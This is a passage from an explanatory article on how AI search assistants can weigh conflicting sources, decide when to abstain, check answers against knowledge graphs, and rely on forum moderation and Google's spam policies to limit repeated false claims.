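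These objections are good reasons not to let a source's type decide the answer, but weaker reasons to ignore sources altogether, since treating every page equally rewards whoever publishes the most pages. A sensible compromise is to weight a source by its record on the kind of claim in question, and to let strong evidence override the weight. Suppose the person behind the forum posts had also photographed a foundation stone carved with 1874, and the operator judged that this multiplied the odds of that date by 50 instead of 2. The odds would become 50 to 25 in favor of 1874, a probability of 67%, despite the two official records against it.

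### Answering or abstaining

Once the operator has a probability for each date, the assistant needs a rule for when to give one. If a right answer is worth $G$ to the user and a wrong one costs $L$, answering is better than abstaining when the probability $p$ that the answer is right satisfies

$$pG > (1 - p)L, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{L}{L + G}.$$

If a wrong date does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the assistant should give a date only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. In the worked example, 1847 has a probability of 93%, so the assistant would answer. If the newspaper turned out to have copied the logbook, only one independent record would remain. The odds of 1874 would rise to 2 to 5, the probability of 1847 would fall to 71%, and the assistant should abstain.

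An assistant that abstains could still help by saying that the logbook gives 1847, that several forum posts sharing one source give 1874, and that it can't confirm either. This is more useful than a bare refusal because it gives the reader something to check. It may also be better than falling back on the model's memory, as MIRAGE does, because the model may have learned the false date from the same forum.

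An assistant can also check a finished answer against a trusted database. In their study of medical misinformation in training data, Alber and colleagues did this with a biomedical knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between items such as a drug and the disease it treats. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the check caught 91.9% of unsafe responses and had an F1 score of 85.7%. Those figures imply a precision of about 80% (the article gives 81.3%, which is slightly inconsistent with them), so roughly one in five warnings was a false alarm. The share of false alarms would be higher if unsafe responses were rarer in ordinary use than in the test.

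This check doesn't depend on the retrieved pages, so forum posts can't override the database, however many there are. It works best for subjects such as medicine, where specialists maintain large collections of accepted facts. Such a database can lag behind new research, and it probably wouldn't include the date of an obscure lighthouse.

### Removing false posts from forums and search results

Forums and search engines can act before any of this is necessary. Moderators can often see things that a search assistant can't, such as a group of new accounts posting about the same product within an hour, or a member's sudden change of subject. Deleting seven copies of a post would also help every assistant that searches the forum. But an assistant can repeat a page within a day of publication, before a moderator deals with it, and strict rules can silence sincere members, as one moderator of r/biohackers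 feared. Nobody seems to have published measurements of how much moderation reduces false answers from assistants.

Google's spam policies now count attempts to manipulate the generative AI responses in its search engine as spam. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) dates the change to 15 May 2026 and describes it as a clarification that existing rules apply to AI answers. Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* reports that Google may take action against sites that break the rules.

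The rules give Google a clear basis for acting against a company that floods the web with invented reviews. They are less suited to the lighthouse posts, since a person who sincerely repeats a wrong date isn't trying to manipulate anything. They also cover only Google's own search results, so a thread that Google demotes could still reach an assistant that uses a different search engine.
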